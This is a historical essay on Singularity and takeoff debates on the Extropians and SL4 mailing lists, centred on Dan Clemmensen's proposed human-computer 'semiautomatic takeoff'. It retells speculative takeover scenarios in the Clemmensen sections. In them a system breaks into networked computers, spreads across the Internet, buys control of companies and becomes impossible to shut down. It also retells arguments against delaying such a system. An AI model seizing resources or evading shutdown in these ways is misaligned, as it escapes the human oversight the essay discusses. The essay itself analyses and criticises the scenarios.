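# The Singularity on early transhumanist mailing lists, and the idea of a semiautomatic takeoff

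## What the Singularity meant, and where it was discussed

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes further change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. The idea goes back to remarks by mathematicians in the 1940s and 1950s, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave it its best-known form in 1993. After that, its most persistent students were transhumanists, who hope to use technology to take people past their biological limits. They did much of their arguing on Internet mailing lists, where a message to one address reached every subscriber and any subscriber could reply.

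A good part of the argument was about takeoff, the period in which intelligence rises from roughly human level to far above it. Subscribers disagreed over how long it would last and whether it would start in a computer, in a network, or in people with improved brains. They also disagreed, though less openly, over how much of the work people would still do. Most later accounts focus on the scenario in which a machine rewrites itself alone, but subscribers also described scenarios in which improvement is rapid and people still do part of the work in each round, from a system to its improved successor.

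### Good's intelligence explosion

The mechanism came from the British statistician Irving John Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, spent most of his pages on how assemblies of neurons might carry meaning, because he thought people would have to understand the brain better before they could build an ultraintelligent machine. The passage that people quote is only a few sentences long. In it, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided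 that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

The definition strictly implies only that machines could take over the design of machines. It is a further claim that the process then runs away. If each round of design takes longer than the one before, or yields less, the machines keep improving without an "explosion". Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and he did not specify how long each round would take.

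Good had suggested in 1951 that a machine would probably go from intellectual inferior to superior once it could do its own programming. The remark is quoted in the comments on Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about AI risk, on the forum LessWrong. The comments also quote a 1948 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked whether an automaton could build another more complicated than itself. He thought that automata below a certain level of complication could only build simpler ones, but that above it they might construct "higher entities". By the end of the 1950s Good had nearly the whole argument. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people would hand all the problems of science and technology to the machines and would no longer need to work. He thought that whether this ended in utopia or extermination would depend on how the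 machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

In Good's 1965 account, people need only build the first ultraintelligent machine, and such machines will then design all the later ones. This is an autonomous takeoff, in which machines carry out every step of their own improvement, at least in design. But the argument applies only once the first ultraintelligent machine exists, and until then people and machines share the work. Good thought machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people had more imagination. Someone would also have to manufacture the vast artificial neural circuitry he expected, which is a separate task from designing it.

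Later retellings leave even less room for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who wrote a great deal on both of the lists described below, explains Good's phrase on his website as the idea of an AI that could "rewrite itself". A program that edits its own code needs no factory between rounds of improvement. This is a natural update for the age of software, but Good's machine designs other machines, so Yudkowsky's explanation makes the loop look tighter than it was in Good's account.

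### Vinge's essay

Vinge gave the idea its name and predicted a date by which it would happen. He presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and the *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version that winter. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already recalled a conversation in which von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human affairs. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, meant the creation of superhuman minds. Without such minds, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

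Vinge expected rapid progress because of an analogy with evolution. Animals solve problems mostly at the pace of natural selection, which has to try things out in the world. Humans can run the trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would open a gap like the one between humans and other animals. And since a superhuman mind could help create further superhuman minds, each step should come sooner than the last. Vinge quoted I. J. Good and said that he had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

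Vinge expected all this within thirty years. Charles Platt, a fellow science-fiction writer, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the estimate on the steady improvement of computer hardware and allowed that it could be wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had estimated that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away, while a minority suspected that single neurons compute so much that machines were ten orders of magnitude short. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, progress in hardware might level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. He therefore thought the runaway required some automation of design, though he did not say that machines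 would have to do all of it.

His list of routes supports this, since all but the first involve people. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might wake up together with their users. The interface between a person and a computer might become so intimate that one could reasonably count the user as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the natural human intellect.

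Vinge grouped the network and interface routes under the name Intelligence Amplification. The more usual phrase, intelligence augmentation (IA), also covers implants and biology. He thought IA was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He reckoned that even in 1993, a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. Some of the projects he proposed were practical, such as letting teams of a human and a chess program enter tournaments. He also suggested building displays that let a person's intuition steer searches that programmers normally leave to the machine alone, and decision-support systems in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user. He thought the Internet, as a combined human and machine tool, was advancing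 fastest of all.

He had hoped that augmenting people would offer a safer path, but admitted that he hadn't found one. He wrote that augmenting individuals creates a "rather sinister elite", and that people bring millions of years of competitive evolution with them. A mind built from scratch might be kinder than one shaped by that evolution. His concern applies wherever people offer a human in the loop as a reassurance.

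Readers of the essay could take the Singularity to be about speed or about strangeness, and Vinge later leaned toward strangeness. In a message to the Extropians list in September 1998, he reduced his point to two claims, neither about the rate of progress: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and once it exists, progress will take forms that are qualitatively harder to understand. Some people on the list liked to say that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect. Hal Finney (1998), a programmer and cryptographer, objected that insects predict humans rather well, at the level of detail that insects care about. A butterfly treats a large animal as a threat to avoid, and it is often right. People might similarly foresee a few simple things about minds far beyond their own.

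By then the word's meaning was already changing. LessWrong's wiki follows Yudkowsky in separating three schools: accelerating change, which it ascribes to the inventor Ray Kurzweil and his exponential curves; Vinge's event horizon, beyond which nobody can predict the future; and Good's intelligence explosion. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found, gave a plainer definition in its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004). It defined the Singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, which could be reached by several independent routes, including AI, brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering and the emulation of scanned brains. This definition allows for a slow Singularity, and for one in which humans themselves become more intelligent.

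### The Extropians list and SL4

The Extropians took their name from "extropy", coined as the opposite of entropy, and leaned towards technological optimism and libertarian politics. Their mailing list started in 1991, according to Muehlhauser. Contributors included Max More, a philosopher and co-founder of the Extropy Institute; Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley; the philosopher Nick Bostrom; Finney; and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, described its usual content as spectacular technology, feats of reasoning, "anarchocapitalistic ethics" and sometimes heated debates about policy in the remote future. At its best, he thought, the list was a group of extremely intelligent people throwing off sparks.

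Messages from the list's early years are mostly unavailable. Harvey Newstrom, another subscriber, recalled in 1999 that the list had once been for paying members only, that they were not allowed to copy messages to anyone else, and that nobody had archived the first period. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared this to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Muehlhauser says instead that an early archive exists, but that the subscribers had agreed to keep it private, so publishing it would require everyone's permission. He collected what he could find from 1998 onward, and the set turned out to include messages from 1996 and 1997 too. It contains roughly 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors. The gap in the record means that a proposal that first appears in 1996 may have been old news to people who had subscribed since 1991.

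SL4 grew out of the same crowd. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked how startling an idea about the future is. Its founding date is unclear, but it was running by 12 March 2000, when a subscriber forwarded a newspaper article about the computer scientist Bill Joy, who feared that new technologies could bring about something like human extinction. The message survives because Greg A (2000), the head of a small software company, quoted it in a reply three weeks later. (He recommended more automation.)

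A year before that, Yudkowsky had launched a restricted list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible. He was responding to complaints that the Extropians rarely discussed what to do now, that none of them had the resources to do it, and that too many of the posts were poor. The new list barred philosophy and debate about the future and referred both back to the Extropians. SL4 was a separate venture that did allow debate, but Yudkowsky warned in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, an invitation to an online meeting early in 2002, that the list preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics".

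That meeting took place on a chat server lent by the Extropy Institute. According to SL4's chat page, the two organisations shared a machine but were not affiliated, though there was considerable overlap between the people in their chat rooms. Wei Dai, a programmer, is a fair example of someone who took part in both communities. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows him on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003 and on SL4 from 2002 to 2008. He also put up a mirror of the Extropians archive.

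Few of these people were writing formal papers on the subject. They posted drafts or half-formed thoughts, and the others attacked them. In his September 1998 message, Vinge quoted with approval an apology by another subscriber, Doug Bailey, who had written his post in one pass because he would never have posted a polished version. This practice got ideas out early but made them hard to define precisely. Hanson complained the same month that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. As a result, he said, discussion broke up into a list of possibilities, and no single view got enough criticism to make progress.

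A December 2001 thread on how the Singularity would take off shows what he meant. Spike Jones asked the believers in a sudden takeoff whether a misguided lesser AI might try to stop a friendly one from growing, as a sort of machine Luddite. Charlie Stross, a science-fiction writer, replied in *Re: how shall the singularity take off?* (Stross, 2001) that they ought to consider another kind of entity, the limited liability company, which can own property, follow instructions and give instructions to other companies. His point was interesting, but it was no longer about how the takeoff would go.

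Authors also changed their views after posting. Yudkowsky now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, so his messages from those years are good evidence of what he argued then but not of what he thinks now.

### Speed and automation are separate questions

In his 1998 message, Vinge described three possible futures: no Singularity, or none that anyone could recognise; a hard takeoff, which is sudden; and a soft takeoff, which is gradual. He added that many different mechanisms could produce either kind of takeoff. The terms "hard" and "soft" therefore describe a takeoff's speed and don't specify who does the work.

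In practice, participants often conflated the two. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: making microsingularities*, contrasted slow augmentation through expensive brain implants with a superintelligence whose nanotechnology would make the last hunter-gatherers transhuman on the same day as him. He added that a significant faction found the "Slow Singularity" silly. His contrast associates slow change with people and fast change with machines. This is understandable, because brains are slower than circuits and each step that waits for a person looks like a delay.

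The speed of a takeoff depends on how long each round lasts and how much it gains, and people can contribute even when rounds are short. Suppose that a system doubles its ability every week, and that people spend one day of each week deciding what it should try next. After ten weeks it is about a thousand times more able than it was. That is a hard takeoff, but it would stop without those people. Now suppose that a machine designs its own successors without any help but needs two years to build and equip a factory for each. After ten years it has completed only five rounds.

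"Semiautomatic takeoff" is a convenient description of the first case, in which machines do much of the improving but each round still needs human work or decisions. No one on the Extropians list or SL4 is known to have coined the phrase. Members of those lists had words for fast and slow takeoffs but no settled word for this kind.

None of them sorted their scenarios this way, but the scenarios cover all four combinations. Vinge's first route, in which a computer wakes up, is a fast and autonomous takeoff. In 1993 he imagined researchers who thought they were just tweaking some parameters, and asked what the world would be like a month or two later, or a day or two. In 1998 he still saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff from AI. IA could be a fast takeoff that needs people. Vinge agreed that it might be slow to develop but might be explosive once it happened. LessWrong's entry also says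 that people with computer-augmented or genetically altered brains could drive an intelligence explosion.

The slow takeoff that includes people is called Metaman, after a book by Gregory Stock in which humanity and its machines grow together into one global organism. Vinge expected this takeoff to be very "gentle". An audience member at a 1982 AI conference had even told him that it had happened centuries ago.

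A slow takeoff by machines alone is harder to find. The nearest example is Hanson's reply to Finney, who had suggested that computers would eventually supply nearly all of the world's problem-solving power. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument, assumed that computing power would keep growing at its current rate, and got an economy that doubles perhaps every two years. That is growth of about 41 percent a year, which is very fast for an economy but much slower than Vinge's day or two. The example fits loosely, since Hanson was asking how much of the total brainpower is electronic, and an economy can run mostly on computers while people still take part in each round.

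In the IA case, it is unclear whether someone whose brain works as one system with a computer, and who can do things no unaided person could, counts as the human in the loop. The least arbitrary test is probably whether the next round could begin without that person's contribution. If it could not, the person counts. Vinge's augmented researchers therefore count as long as the machinery attached to them cannot do the job by itself.

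## Dan Clemmensen's proposal: people and computers as one improving system

Vinge had listed ways people and computers might become superhuman together, but had not described how such a takeoff would happen. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who worked with data communications equipment, tried to do so in some detail. Clemmensen (1996) argued in *Paths to the Singularity* that the first superhuman intelligence would probably consist of a computer system and one or more people, and that it would be using every computer on the Internet within hours. In January 2002 he told the SL4 list that he had lost the essay. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, posted his copy, dated 20 April 1996, to the list the same day.

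The repost seems to have drawn no replies on SL4. But by then the Extropians had been arguing with Clemmensen about the idea on and off for more than five years, and their messages are the best record of how people responded to it.

### Why a collaboration would come first

Clemmensen pictured technical progress as an exponential curve that steepens whenever people cross a threshold, as they did with the printing press and the computer. He warned that this was only an analogy, not even a "non-rigorous mathematical model". The Singularity would be a threshold that let people produce the equivalent of further thresholds in rapid succession. He thought this required only an entity modestly more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and by intelligence he meant just "technical creativity". Because the entity would consist of technology, it could start improving itself at once.

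He doubted most of the usual candidates for starting the process. A nanotechnological assembler, a device that builds other devices with atomic precision, could do it, mainly by producing huge amounts of computing power. He did not see how genetic engineers could produce much cleverer people quickly. Neural implants would help only if a better connection could release untapped potential in the brain, which he regarded as unproven. AI research had been disappointing, and as an outsider he thought it still had major gaps to fill.

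A collaboration, by contrast, requires no breakthrough in cognitive science or neuroscience. The human does whatever the computer can't yet do. Every part of the system is useful as soon as it exists, so people will build the parts one at a time for ordinary commercial reasons. Clemmensen argued on the Extropians list in September 1996 that people have no firm basis for improving human cognition because they don't understand its basics, but they do understand computers and already know how to build better ones. In May 1998 he added that the computer need not start at human level, because the human can provide creative direction and match patterns. The necessary hardware might therefore already exist.

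This is a good argument about which kind of superhuman intelligence would come first, because people will probably build something from useful parts sooner than something that depends on an unknown discovery. It is a weaker argument for a sudden takeoff, and may count against one. If each tool is useful on its own, people will adopt each one as it appears, and the gains will arrive over years.

### The division of labour and the interface

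In Clemmensen's scheme, people set the goals, recognise patterns and make the decisions. The computer stores and retrieves information, does the brute calculation and correlation, and presents the results. He considered this a practical division that needed no deep theory.

The computer has to give the human a great deal of information quickly, while the human only has to convey decisions, for which a joystick and a microphone would be enough. Clemmensen thought the visual system was already well suited to receiving information at that rate. His models were two video games, the flight simulator Fury 3 and Doom, in which the player runs through a labyrinth. He wrote that such games present information as fast as a person can absorb it. The software would turn a technical problem into a similar moving scene. Since most people can't visualise more than three dimensions, it would have to compress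 the many dimensions of a mathematical model into three of space and one of time, and use colour, texture and familiar objects such as buildings or animals for the rest.

He gave no worked example, but a round might go as follows. A performance monitor, a kind of tool he did discuss, measures which parts of the system's own software run most often. The computer draws those parts as tall buildings. The human flies towards a building, looks at a few possible replacements for that part and picks one, and the computer installs it. The whole system then runs faster and draws the next scene.

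Clemmensen admitted the software was the hard part. It would have to combine programming tools, graphics and decision support (programs that help people choose among options). He said he didn't know much about decision support and had looked it up on the search engine AltaVista.

When Clemmensen asked about the lost essay in 2002, he recalled thinking in 1996 that the system needed new peripherals, and said he had changed his mind shortly afterwards. The essay is less definite than he remembered, since in it he wrote that existing hardware was probably enough, although he expected displays the size of eyeglasses to arrive before the Singularity. By May 1998 he said that a mouse and a monitor would be enough. This left software as the only obstacle, and made it harder to explain why nothing had happened yet.

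### From hours to three weeks

Clemmensen called the first superhuman entity the ">Web". It would first rewrite its own software until it was making the best possible use of all the computers available to it, probably every computer on the Internet. He expected this to take a few hours at most.

After that, its main handicap is that it can't handle physical matter. It acquires controlling interests in suitable companies, sends them specifications for automated machine tools, uses those tools to build more tools, and orders more computers. Clemmensen estimated that a human-level intelligence would need between a few days and three weeks for this. The >Web might need only hours, since it could search all public information for companies that had the best equipment, needed orders or would be easy to take over. He did not explain the three-week figure, which looks optimistic, since designing,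 building and installing a new machine tool usually takes months.

Once the >Web controls enough machinery, it can build nanotechnological assemblers. Clemmensen thought its growth from then on was impossible to predict. He called whatever resulted S, and suggested that S might turn the Sun into a neutron star to get a faster computer.

In a message to the Extropians in October 1996, Clemmensen retold the beginning as a story about one person. A graduate student is programming at two in the morning when he should be studying for an English exam. He has connected a decision-support system to a knowledge base and a graphical display, and he tests it by optimising its own prototype. This works, so he installs the new version and optimises his operating system, then his hacking program, then all the workstations in the dormitory, which he takes over through the network. He rewrites the program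 to run on many machines at once. At about four he breaks into the campus computers, and by six his program has spread across the entire Web. Before the stock market closes that afternoon, he has bought control of several companies.

### Can a person keep up?

The student makes roughly seven improvements in four hours, or about one every half hour. Anyone can make decisions that often, so the joystick doesn't limit the pace. Clemmensen believed that people could decide much faster, and told doubters to watch a child playing a flight simulator. List members returned in September 1998 to the general question of how far human time limits a loop.

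But a flight simulator is designed so that every choice is visible and its result appears at once. Someone deciding whether to replace an operating system needs to know whether the new one works, and a serious fault may not show for days. If the student stops to check, the rounds get longer. If he approves whatever the machine proposes, they stay short, but he contributes very little.

The display poses a similar difficulty. To turn a complicated problem into a scene that someone can steer through, the software has to leave out almost everything. To choose well what to keep, it must already have recognised the important patterns, which was supposed to be the human's job. Clemmensen allowed for the computer to ask the human how to present the data, but a person who has to work out a new view for each problem is no longer working as fast as someone playing Doom.

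Clemmensen's posts also leave unclear when the human would stop contributing. In August 1996 Clemmensen wrote that the superintelligence would quickly become able to work out knowledge from scratch faster than it could get it from a person. In July 1998 Clemmensen described the first version as a chain of development tools plus a human programmer, with the Internet as raw material for its growth. A reply in the thread called the human "just the primer". By January 2002 Clemmensen had given people a longer role, in which ordinary programmers would write software that augments human intelligence, and the augmented people would first enhance themselves and then program a general AI.

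In the 1996 version, it is fairly clear at the start and end whether the next round could begin without the person. At two in the morning, nothing would happen without the student. By the time the >Web is building assemblers, nobody can be choosing its designs, because Clemmensen expected its growth to be beyond human comprehension. He also claimed that the >Web could discover within an hour whatever humanity would otherwise discover in five years, a speed-up of about 44,000 times. It is hard to see what a person could still be deciding at that rate. So the takeoff is semiautomatic for between a few hours and three weeks, and autonomous after that.

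Other people remain part of the process for longer than the student does. While the >Web is ordering machine tools, it has to wait for the employees of the companies that make them. Clemmensen worried that people might stay at home during this period if they realised that their work no longer had any economic meaning, even though the transition still depended on them for electricity and food. These workers are indispensable to the takeoff but have no control over it. They set no goals, make no decisions about the design, and may not even know that the >Web exists.

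### Hanson's objection

Hanson thought that the feedback Clemmensen described had been going on for decades. Their argument ran through September and October 1996. Hanson first suggested that people may be smart just because of what they know and how fast they think. In that case, an agent that could alter its own hardware would get one big jump in speed, followed by diminishing returns as it used up the easy improvements. Clemmensen replied that he didn't need any deeper theory of intelligence. Computers could make existing people faster and more knowledgeable, and a more intelligent researcher could then find further ways to increase intelligence.

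Hanson kept asking why this should produce faster growth than earlier technologies had. Clemmensen said the crux was that cars, trains and radio do not augment intelligence as computers are likely to. Pressed again, he argued that the computer contributes substantially to the intelligence of the joint entity, and that computers are improving exponentially, much faster than the other technologies did. He added that the more intelligent an entity is, the sooner it can develop ways of augmenting intelligence, and concluded that the feedback is therefore fast.

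Hanson replied by pointing to the history of the computer industry. The cost and speed of computers had improved at a roughly constant rate for four decades, even though the industry had doubled in size many times, hired far more researchers and given them far more computers. Either this growth made little difference to the rate, or it only just made up for the growing difficulty of designing computers. He asked how much more intelligence and computing it would take before the new effect appeared.

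This objection is serious because engineers using computers to design better computers already formed a semiautomatic loop, which had produced steady exponential growth but no takeoff. Clemmensen needed to explain why the next stage would be different, and said that the effect would start with the first joint human and computer entity, in which the computer would contribute directly to intelligence. Hanson replied that he had no idea what such an entity was if present-day computer users didn't qualify. Clemmensen tried to explain with the examples of the flight simulator and the student. Hanson pointed out that people already make rapid decisions at computers when they play war games, trade securities or surf the web, and that "high decision rates don't imply fast economic growth".

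Clemmensen's last answer was that the Internet had not yet reached critical mass. It might lack computing power, or a single piece of software such as a visualisation package. Once it had everything it needed, one seed could set off the change. Hanson replied that machines had been joining the Internet for a long time and that software of all these kinds already existed, so he called the idea wishful thinking, which I think is slightly harsh.

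Hanson had the stronger argument. Past growth can't rule out a threshold that nobody has crossed yet, but Clemmensen never said how much computing power was enough, or what the missing program would do that existing ones did not.

### The supercooled Internet and the forecast of 2006

Clemmensen kept the idea of a missing seed, and in May 1998 compared the Internet to a supercooled liquid, which stays liquid below its freezing point until someone drops in a crystal. The liquid was the unused computing power, and the crystal was some program that no one had written.

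In the same message he admitted that he had settled on a single human, an instantaneous takeoff and a single resulting entity, out of a wide range of possibilities. He still gave pure AI almost no chance of coming first, because he thought it was harder than a collaboration between people and computers. But he now considered his case against larger groups weak, and thought that a laboratory workgroup or even an Internet mailing list could start the takeoff.

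Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computer scientist, took up the invitation two days later. He agreed that human-computer collaboration was the most likely path to superintelligence, but he did not believe that one breakthrough would turn its inventor into a god overnight. A system for designing software might improve quickly until the user interface became the bottleneck. Further progress would then require research on interfaces, which might depend on yet another field. He observed that no single person can build a car from scratch, because the knowledge of mining, refining, metalworking and electronics is spread among thousands of people. Superintelligence might need a similar range of skills, with a whole community trying different solutions in parallel.

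Sandberg expected the process to take a few years and involve more than a few thousand people. Building new hardware takes time, mistakes set the work back, and people sleep a third of the day. His version is also a semiautomatic takeoff, and it fits Clemmensen's premises better than the scenario of the student's night does. If collaboration tools are useful from the start and people develop them incrementally, many people will be using and improving them at once.

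In August 1996 Clemmensen predicted that work on software tools and visual display would lead to the Singularity within ten years. Clemmensen (2001), in *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen*, still expected it no later than 2006, but recalled his own advice to disregard any prediction made more than a year ahead. In January 2002 another subscriber, Rafal Smigrodzki, mentioned a Singularity "as predicted in 2006", and Yudkowsky replied that he knew of nobody but Clemmensen who predicted that. Smigrodzki (2002), in *When Singularity?*, had thought the forecast was Yudkowsky's, but a search of the archives showed that Yudkowsky had given a range of 2008 to 2025.

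Clemmensen conceded that his date was arbitrary and called it a guess, though "not completely ridiculous". He explained that under the phase-change model, a superintelligence could appear without warning, and the breakthrough it needed would get smaller as computing power grew. This made the forecast almost impossible to check before 2006, which passed without a Singularity. The failure is evidence against his timing and his belief that the hardware was already sufficient, but it is much weaker evidence against his idea that people and computers would reach a Singularity together.

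### The founders' aims and the case against delay

If the first superhuman intelligence includes a person, it matters who that person is. Clemmensen recognised this danger and wrote that if the initial collaborators were racist, fascist, communist or fundamentalist, the >Web might "do something weird" until it outgrew their ideas.

He gave no reason why it would outgrow them. He had defined intelligence as technical creativity, and a fascist can become a much better engineer and still be a fascist. His later reasoning also suggests the opposite. In August 1996 Clemmensen observed that greater intelligence makes most goals easier to achieve, so an entity will probably seek more of it whatever its final goal. But an entity that improves itself to achieve a goal has reason to keep that goal. Even a temporary fascist phase could do permanent damage if it came in the weeks when the >Web was taking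 control of manufacturing.

His case against delay also assumes that the makers have little lasting influence. Clemmensen argued that S will be either good or bad. If it is bad, delay is probably futile, and if it is good, delay denies its benefits to everyone who dies in the meantime and means that more species and ecosystems are lost. He also argued against waiting in order to design a good S, because another group may create S first, S may have turned out good anyway, or it may be bad regardless of the effort. He concluded that work on the >Web should come first, and that most human activity other than this work and maintaining civilisation was "make-work".

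Even if S is bad, delaying it isn't futile, because the people it would kill get to live longer. The more important objection is that design might affect whether S turns out good or bad, as Good had thought in 1959. In the mid-1990s slightly under one percent of the world's population died each year. Suppose that a good S would have saved all of them and a bad S would kill everyone. Counting only people already alive, a year's delay then breaks even if the work done in that year lowers the chance of a bad S by about one percentage point. Clemmensen's argument requires the effect to be smaller than that, and he offered little evidence about its size.

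The point about rival groups is stronger, because one careful group can't delay the Singularity if a careless one goes ahead. But that is as much a reason to seek agreement among the groups as it is to hurry. Clemmensen also did not expect that people could stop the process at a late stage. He thought that shutting down the networks would cause economic havoc and would probably fail once the >Web controlled more than a few computers.

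In July 1998 Clemmensen wrote that a superintelligence's motives were intrinsically unpredictable, but that he hoped for benevolence and thought the potential benefit was worth the risk. Eight days later he told Hanson that he could not reasonably defend any particular probability for what it would do. It might turn the solar system into a computer, or decide that humanity was wonderful and hide. These positions are hard to reconcile, because judging a risk worthwhile requires at least a rough idea of the odds. Hanson disagreed with Clemmensen's premise, arguing that insight into the future improves incrementally and that there is no sharp boundary beyond which people know nothing.

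### Tools for ordinary users

Other Extropians were interested in better tools but didn't want a superintelligence overnight. In December 1996 Max M Rasmussen, an interface designer, asked why anyone needed AI to reach the Singularity. He argued that word processors already had more knowledge of writing and formatting built into them than earlier text editors, without being sentient or having ideas of their own. He wanted a tool for making tools, with an interface simple enough for people to keep control and direct development. Douglas Engelbart's laboratory had pursued a similar aim in the 1960s.

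James Rogers, another subscriber, called such a tool in some ways the "Holy Grail" of software development, but said that detailed control over what a program does adds complexity almost by definition. Rasmussen answered that the purpose of a high-level language is to let people do less, more efficiently. Both were probably right, and together their remarks describe a trade-off. A simpler tool gets more done per decision because it handles many of the smaller decisions automatically.

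Steve Witham, a programmer, took this further, arguing that anything that presents the choices in tool design more clearly to a person will be equally useful to an AI, and that an interface so good it no longer needs the user is an AI. He also doubted that people would keep control. A servant can steer a master's decisions by filtering information and presenting choices in a certain way, and software can have the same effect without any deceit, because every program has some point of view built into it. In Clemmensen's scheme, the computer presents the choices and the human decides, so the person might go on making every decision while having less and less influence over the outcome.

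In *Better tools for people to use*, Witham (1996) still shared Rasmussen's aim of letting people who know a subject create the programs for it, in a style that makes sense to them. He compared having programmers do it all in C++ to living in a society ruled by plumbers or lawyers. Rasmussen and Witham cared about how many people would be in the loop, whereas Clemmensen thought one was enough.

The word "semi-automated" came up in January 1998, but it described programming, not a takeoff. David Musick had proposed a very high-level language that would do the boring parts of a programmer's work. Clark (1998), in *Semi-Automated Programming*, replied that this had been the goal from the start and that there had been a lot of progress, but that people's ambitions grow as their tools get smarter. If so, better tools need not reduce the human work in each round, because people use the time they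 save to attempt harder programs. This might also help explain the steady growth that Hanson had pointed to.

Samantha Atkins, a software architect, gave the most specific account of what people contribute. Eight days before Broderick reposted Clemmensen's essay, she answered a suggestion on the Extropians list that the solution to failed software projects was to stop humans from programming anything. She said that the tricky part is the design, not writing the code, and that design is also the hardest part to automate because people have to keep refining it from several perspectives. She expected that an early AI could be very good at choosing existing components, balancing them against a set of requirements and producing new components for local use. Creating whole libraries and finding useful abstractions for a class of problems would take a much more sophisticated AI.

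Atkins hoped that every software engineer dreamed of automating more of their work, and that society would arrange things so that doing so wasn't suicidal. But she thought it unclear whether anyone could remove people from the loop entirely as long as people used the software and helped maintain it. That condition holds for most commercial software. It holds less well for the student's program, which is its own main user and, after the first few rounds, does most of its own maintenance. That program would need people only as long as they were better than the program at finding the abstractions, and Atkins's description of that work suggests that it takes much longer than half an hour.

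## The September 1998 debate: does a human in the loop slow the explosion?

Clemmensen had assumed that a person could make decisions fast enough to keep pace with an improving machine. In September 1998, during a debate about Vinge's idea of the Singularity, the Extropians took up the more general question of whether a process that includes people can run away at all. Hanson organised the debate because conversations about the Singularity usually ranged too widely for anyone to examine a single claim. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998) lists the 34 people he invited to comment, including Clemmensen, Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied, and for two weeks from 6 September anyone on the list could join in.

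Vinge had warned that university work might make his contributions slow and brief, as Hanson (1998) told the list in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*. Most of the argument about speed was between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

### From understanding to timing

Hanson's website has fifteen of the messages, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). In the first, Finney asked whether anyone could understand posthumans, a question he had already asked in July. Besides the butterfly that avoids people, he mentioned lice, ants and cockroaches, which live off people successfully without knowing much about them. He thought humans might predict a few things about posthumans from general principles, and suggested that Hanson's reasoning about selection and evolution might be an example.

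Hanson (1998) turned to timing on the same day, in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*. Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, so his remaining question was about timing. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that descendants who worked on their technology for another billion years might build superhuman minds and live in a world that is hard to picture now. Vinge, by contrast, expected such minds within a few decades and the strange world within a few years after that.

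Vinge supported this with the analogy to evolution from his 1993 essay. Hanson took the analogy to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He pointed out that progress had accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, while human brains ran at the same speed. He also noted that processors had become enormously faster during the twentieth century without much increase in economic growth.

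Finney answered that there might be a threshold, and that computers might still supply too little of the world's thinking to matter. He added that laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them, with some people rushing ahead and others hanging back, which he called "social shear". Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could use, and that the rate at which people absorb change had long been a limiting factor.

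If Hanson was right, people already slow the loop by taking a long time to adopt inventions, and inventing faster won't help much until they adopt faster too. But this limit applies only to improvements that the rest of society has to adopt. A new operating system needs customers, whereas a program that rewrites itself in a laboratory can run the new version the same day.

### Vinge's ranking

On 16 September, Vinge (1998) responded to the discussion as a whole in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, without directly addressing Finney's question. He divided the possible futures into no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff, then ranked four specific outcomes from most to least probable, though he called betting on them "really foolish".

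He ranked a very hard takeoff with "fine-grained distribution" first, meaning that a superhuman intelligence arises from large numbers of small computing processes spread across a network. This idea had impressed him since he wrote the essay. His second scenario was that no Singularity happens, because people never get beyond software engineering as they know it and fail to manage the complexity. Intelligence augmentation tied for third with Metaman, the gradual merging of humanity with its machines. He left fifth place blank.

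Vinge ranked the two routes that most clearly include people below both a sudden takeoff in a network and a failure to take off. He gave no probabilities, so third place could mean 20 percent or 2 percent. The ranking doesn't imply that people make a takeoff slow, since Vinge thought augmentation might turn explosive. He added that it could "sneak up on us" from research that did not seem relevant to the public.

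Human limits matter most in his second outcome. If people have to write the software and it becomes too complicated for them, the process stalls before its speed becomes relevant.

Three days later Vinge explained that distributed systems seemed strange to him partly because their processes constantly form and dissolve. If some of those processes were as capable as a human, he thought, the idea of a self that persists through the change would start to break down. He found it hard to describe this as people simply moving on to better things. It would be equally hard to identify the human in such a loop.

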